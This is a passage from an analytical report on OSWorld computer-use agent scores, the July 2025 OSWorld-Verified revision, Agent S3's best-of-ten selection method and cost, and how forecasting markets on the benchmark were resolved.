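Scores have risen considerably since June, but developers have tested under different conditions. Steel.dev listed these results in late November 2026:

| System | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified the tasks and grading |
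| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Test by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own test; also a co-author |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |

The offline subset has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring new software. The benchmark's developers also changed some tasks and grading in August, so even results on the full set may not be comparable with those from June. The official leaderboard did little to clarify this because, as of early September, it had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

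Excluding Anthropic's modified version, the best full-completion score is 32.0%, up from 20.6% at launch. Simular's agent is six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but almost four points behind on full completion. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its full-completion score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

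## How the disputes over OSWorld-Verified and repeated attempts were settled

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the benchmark, on 28 July 2025, when the Manifold market had five months left to run and no rule about revisions. In October, a system that made ten attempts at every task took the top score. The winning range depended on how AI Digest treated the revision and the repeated attempts.

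### What changed in July 2025

About ten people spent roughly two months on the revision, working through some 300 faults that AI companies and other users had reported. To keep old and new scores comparable, XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and rewrote instructions only where it saw no alternative. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and XLANG Lab decided that an agent should pass whether or not it also double-spaces the blank line between them. A VS Code task was meant to be impossible, but the team realized that an extension could do it. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, so the team replaced them with similar ones, using Ticketek instead of SeatGeek, for example.

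Epoch AI describes the July update as a larger change, affecting most of the instructions as well as the graders. The OSWorld team kept editing afterwards and had changed about 10% of the instructions again by the time of Epoch's review. OSWorld-Verified scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

The revision also changed who ran the tests. Developers had been testing their own agents, and XLANG Lab complained that some had modified tasks to get higher scores. To appear on the new leaderboard, a developer normally gives XLANG Lab the agent's code to run, although trusted institutions can send records of their own runs instead.

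Some scores were higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original OSWorld, and others were lower. A trader on Manifold pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% to almost 36%. The score of OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 36% to about 31% with 100 steps, and from 32.6% to 31.3% with 50.

Repairing graders that reject correct work should raise scores, so the drop in OpenAI's score probably has another cause. One possibility is the software that connects the model to the desktop. XLANG Lab wrote its own for both companies' models, borrowing heavily from an earlier testing project, and a less suitable prompt could easily lower scores by a few points. The before-and-after scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the repairs.

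Nobody appears to have tested people on the revised tasks. XLANG Lab's announcement compared the new scores with the roughly 72% that people scored in the original study, and Xie and colleagues still gave 72.36% on their project page in mid-2026. Using the old human score probably favors the agents, because the repairs would have given the students in that study credit for some correct work too. We don't know how much their score would have risen.

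### Which version counted

After the revision, a trader asked Eli Lifland whether the new results would count, and argued that they shouldn't because they weren't measured to the same standard as all earlier scores. Lifland was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Someone, apparently Lifland, replied and agreed that the original version should settle the question. He planned to e-mail the benchmark's developers for a score on the original tasks and, if they had none, to estimate one or cancel the market.

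According to another comment, the old results were still online, but perhaps nobody would bother to run the old version again. People still tested new models on older versions of SWE-bench, but that benchmark had always been more popular.

An estimate of the score on original OSWorld would have been very hard to defend. A score of 72.6% eventually decided the market, and any downward correction of more than 2.6 points would have changed the winner. The only evidence for a correction came from older agents, whose scores the revision had moved in opposite directions. It had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score by about eight points, and correcting for a rise of that size would have given about 65%, so the 60–70% range would have won. It had lowered OpenAI's score with 100 steps, and correcting for a similar fall would have given about 78%.

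AI Digest used the OSWorld-Verified score with no visible adjustment. This departed from the plan in the comments, but it was probably the least arbitrary choice available.

### Did AI 2027's forecast come true?

The same problem came up on LessWrong, an online forum, where users were checking the *AI 2027* forecast of 65% by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* treated the end of August as the deadline and found the forecast accurate, except that the result came a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on 29 September, and Agent S3 reached 70% a few days later.

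The post credits Aaron Staley with pointing out that *AI 2027* had referred to the original OSWorld, whereas these scores were from OSWorld-Verified. One commenter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to estimate that the best single-attempt system, which scored 63.4% on OSWorld-Verified, would have scored only about 55.6% on the original. By that estimate, the forecast was a "huge miss".

The post's author replied that OpenAI's agent had scored lower after the revision, and that XLANG Lab had meant to repair the old test, not to make a new one. The critic then withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast. He still doubted that people would score about 70% on the revised tasks, since nobody seemed to have checked.

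On OSWorld-Verified, the best official score at the end of August was CoAct-1's 60.8%, so the 65% forecast was about four points too high. Agents passed 65% five weeks later if ten attempts count, and otherwise in November, when Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a later comment on the post, a reader tracking 53 claims from *AI 2027* called the 65% target "basically confirmed, just late", which seems fair. The scenario also had a target of 80% for early 2026, and Holo3 reached 80.4% that April.

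*AI 2027*'s forecast for OSWorld did well compared with its other numerical forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The report's written discussion doesn't cover OSWorld.

### How Agent S3 chose among ten attempts

The same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and different attempts succeed on different tasks. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Agent S3, made by the company Simular, takes advantage of this with best-of-N selection. The agent makes N attempts at a task and chooses one without seeing how the grader scored them.

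Ten copies of the agent start from the same saved state, each on its own virtual machine. Each copy has up to 100 steps to work through the whole task, using the mouse and keyboard or handing part of the job to a helper that writes code.

A model then reviews every action by comparing two screenshots and noting what changed. The first, taken before the action, marks where the pointer was about to click. The second, taken three seconds after the action, includes a close-up of the same spot. This catches cases where the agent missed the Save button but treated the click as successful. The notes on an attempt and its first and last screenshots form a short account of what the agent did.

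Finally, a judge model reads all ten accounts side by side and picks one. OSWorld's script grades only the chosen attempt.

Comparing the attempts directly worked better than rating each one separately. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, averaged 49.8% per attempt. When the judge compared ten of its attempts at each task and chose one, the score rose to 60.2%. Choosing the attempt with the highest separate rating got only 50.4%. With the full GPT-5, selection raised the score from an average of 62.6% to 69.9%, the October 2025 result. In December, Simular used five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 and reached 72.6%.

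The judge still made mistakes. In one task, the user wanted more vibrant colors in a photo. The model writing the notes recorded a setting of −17 as 17, so an attempt that had dulled the photo looked like a success.

### Was it pass@k?

The market's rules excluded pass@k scores. For sets of four attempts, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published these alongside the scores of the attempts that the judge chose:

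| Models making the four attempts | Judge's choice passes | Any attempt passes (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

Agent S3's score was therefore not pass@k. For the pair of models behind the December result, pass@4 would have added 7.5 points.

One Manifold trader reached the same conclusion for partly wrong reasons. The system made ten independent attempts at the whole task, but he wrote that the attempts shared a plan and branched off midway, and that only one ran to the end. He was right that the system never consulted the grader, which is what matters for the definition.

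It is harder to say whether Agent S3 had an unfair advantage over the students. The rule writers' point that people would probably have done better with several attempts also applies to the comparison with Agent S3. A student who could do a task ten times, starting fresh each time, and then compare the results would surely beat one who did it once. The trader answered that people can try out approaches in their heads, but they learn much less from imagining a click than from seeing what it does.

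AI Digest's treatment of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, supports both sides of the dispute. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 because it was the best of five attempts, and wrote that they accepted only one attempt. But their reason was that working engineers can't see the hidden tests. Agent S3 couldn't see OSWorld's grader either, so by that reasoning its score was legitimate.

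However, the judge's instructions look fitted to the benchmark. They include a guideline that the agent must close Chrome's settings tab for changes to take effect, and a warning against altering a spreadsheet's layout. Both are reasonable habits, but including them also helps the judge predict what OSWorld's graders will accept.

The method is also limited in practice because it needs a machine that can be copied, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge. Attempts on somebody's live desktop would interfere with each other. Even separate machines could share an e-mail account or a shopping cart, so ten attempts at sending an invoice could send ten invoices.

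### What ten attempts cost

The rule on cost is a bigger problem for Agent S3. An average attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72, writing the notes cost $0.11, and judging cost $0.03. Ten attempts with notes and judging therefore cost $7.34 if the $0.11 covers all the notes, or $8.33 if it covers the notes on one attempt.

At $30 an hour, the students' median task, which took just under two minutes, would cost about 93 cents, compared with 62 cents at the $20 assumed earlier. Even at the higher wage, Agent S3 cost more than seven times as much as a student. A single attempt would have been within the limit at a wage of $30 but not at $20.

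This compares an average cost with a median time, and some tasks took the students much longer than two minutes. But at $30 an hour, the students' work would have cost as much as the lower figure of $7.34 only if the average task had taken almost 15 minutes. More than two thirds of the tasks took three minutes or less, so the rest would have had to average about 40 minutes, which is hard to believe.

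These costs are for the October version. The December version replaced half of the GPT-5 attempts with Opus 4.5, which was probably more expensive. Unless AI Digest interpreted the limit very loosely, neither score should have counted.

### The AGI Inc. result

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) announced an even higher score in October, 76.26%, for a system called OSAgent. The company trained OSAgent with reinforcement learning. The system checks the outcome of each action and tries to correct mistakes on the next turn.

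The company said the training material included OSWorld tasks, so AI Digest might have had grounds to adjust or disqualify the score. The effect of this training is unknown because the announcement doesn't separate the OSWorld tasks from the synthetic ones or give a score on tasks the agent had never seen. It also doesn't explain why the score of 274.52 is out of 360 tasks instead of the usual 361.

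The OSWorld team listed the result on its leaderboard and later removed it, apparently without publishing a reason. Training on the test is an obvious possible reason, but that is a guess. AGI, Inc. still has the announcement on its website.

Counting OSAgent would not have changed the winning range, since its score of 76.26% also falls between 70% and 80%. Excluding both OSAgent and Agent S3's repeated attempts would have changed it, because the best remaining official score from 2025 was 67.1%. Yutori lists that score for Opus 4.5 with a framework by UiPath, a maker of office automation software. The score is dated 24 December, a week before the deadline.

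### The resolution

AI Digest first gave 66.3% as the best score of 2025, which would have made 60–70% the winning range. It later changed the figure to 72.6%. Epoch AI noted the change in its article on the survey but gave no reason. The first figure matches Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5 and the second matches Agent S3's, so AI Digest either overlooked Agent S3 at first or decided only later that it counted.

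The leaderboard's default view hid results from models that used a framework or a separate coding tool, and at least one experienced Manifold trader hadn't noticed them. Another had bet the wrong way after misreading the rules, thinking that only single models counted and that OSWorld-Verified was excluded. As traders worked this out, they bought shares in the 70–80% range, whose price had reached 83% when the market resolved on 17 January 2026.

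AI Digest's decision also made the forecasts look less accurate. The survey's median forecast of 60% was 6.3 points below the original figure of 66.3% and 12.6 points below the corrected figure of 72.6%. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" before the correction. The median respondent expected the score to rise 35.5 points from 24.5%, but by the corrected figure it rose 48.1.

The correction had the opposite effect for Metaculus. Without it, the June median of 72.3% would have been six points too high, almost as far off as the survey, but it ended up within half a point of the result. Manifold's cash market, settled in February, had an implied median of about 74%, which was also close, but it had given the winning range only a 21% chance and 80–90% a slightly higher one.

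Epoch found that 85.8% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. That figure is probably out of date as well, because the same appendix still uses a score of 66.3% when discussing OSWorld. An interval from 50% to 70%, for example, contains 66.3% but not 72.6%. Since most respondents forecast too low a score, recalculating would probably reduce the share, perhaps to below 80%.

### A margin of less than one task

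Simular (2025) announced Agent S3's December score of 72.6% as the first to pass the human threshold of 72.36% and called it "a historic moment". The lead was 0.24 percentage points, less than the 0.28 points that one of the 361 tasks is worth.

The choice of tasks alone makes the score much less certain than that. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.726 × 0.274 / 361), or about 2.3 points. Agent S3 could easily have scored 70% or 75% on another set of 361 tasks. The students' score on those tasks would have tended to move in the same direction, but there is no reason to expect the two scores to stay within a quarter of a point of each other.

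Scores also vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. Over ten runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 and no selection had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 72.6% score comes from one run of the full procedure. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also chose the pairing of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 because it did best among 11 combinations on OSWorld itself, and choosing this way tends to favor a combination that was partly lucky.

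OSWorld's graders may have lowered Agent S3's score more than all of this. On 159 tasks in the October run, some of the ten attempts passed and others failed. The judge picked a passing attempt on 78.4% of these tasks. When the researchers inspected the judge's 35 or so apparent mistakes, they decided that most of the chosen attempts were correct and that OSWorld's scripts had been too strict. Counting these as successes would raise the October score from 69.9% to 76.3%. But the researchers rechecked only choices that the scripts had failed, so the correction could only raise the score, and the students' failures were never rechecked in the same way.
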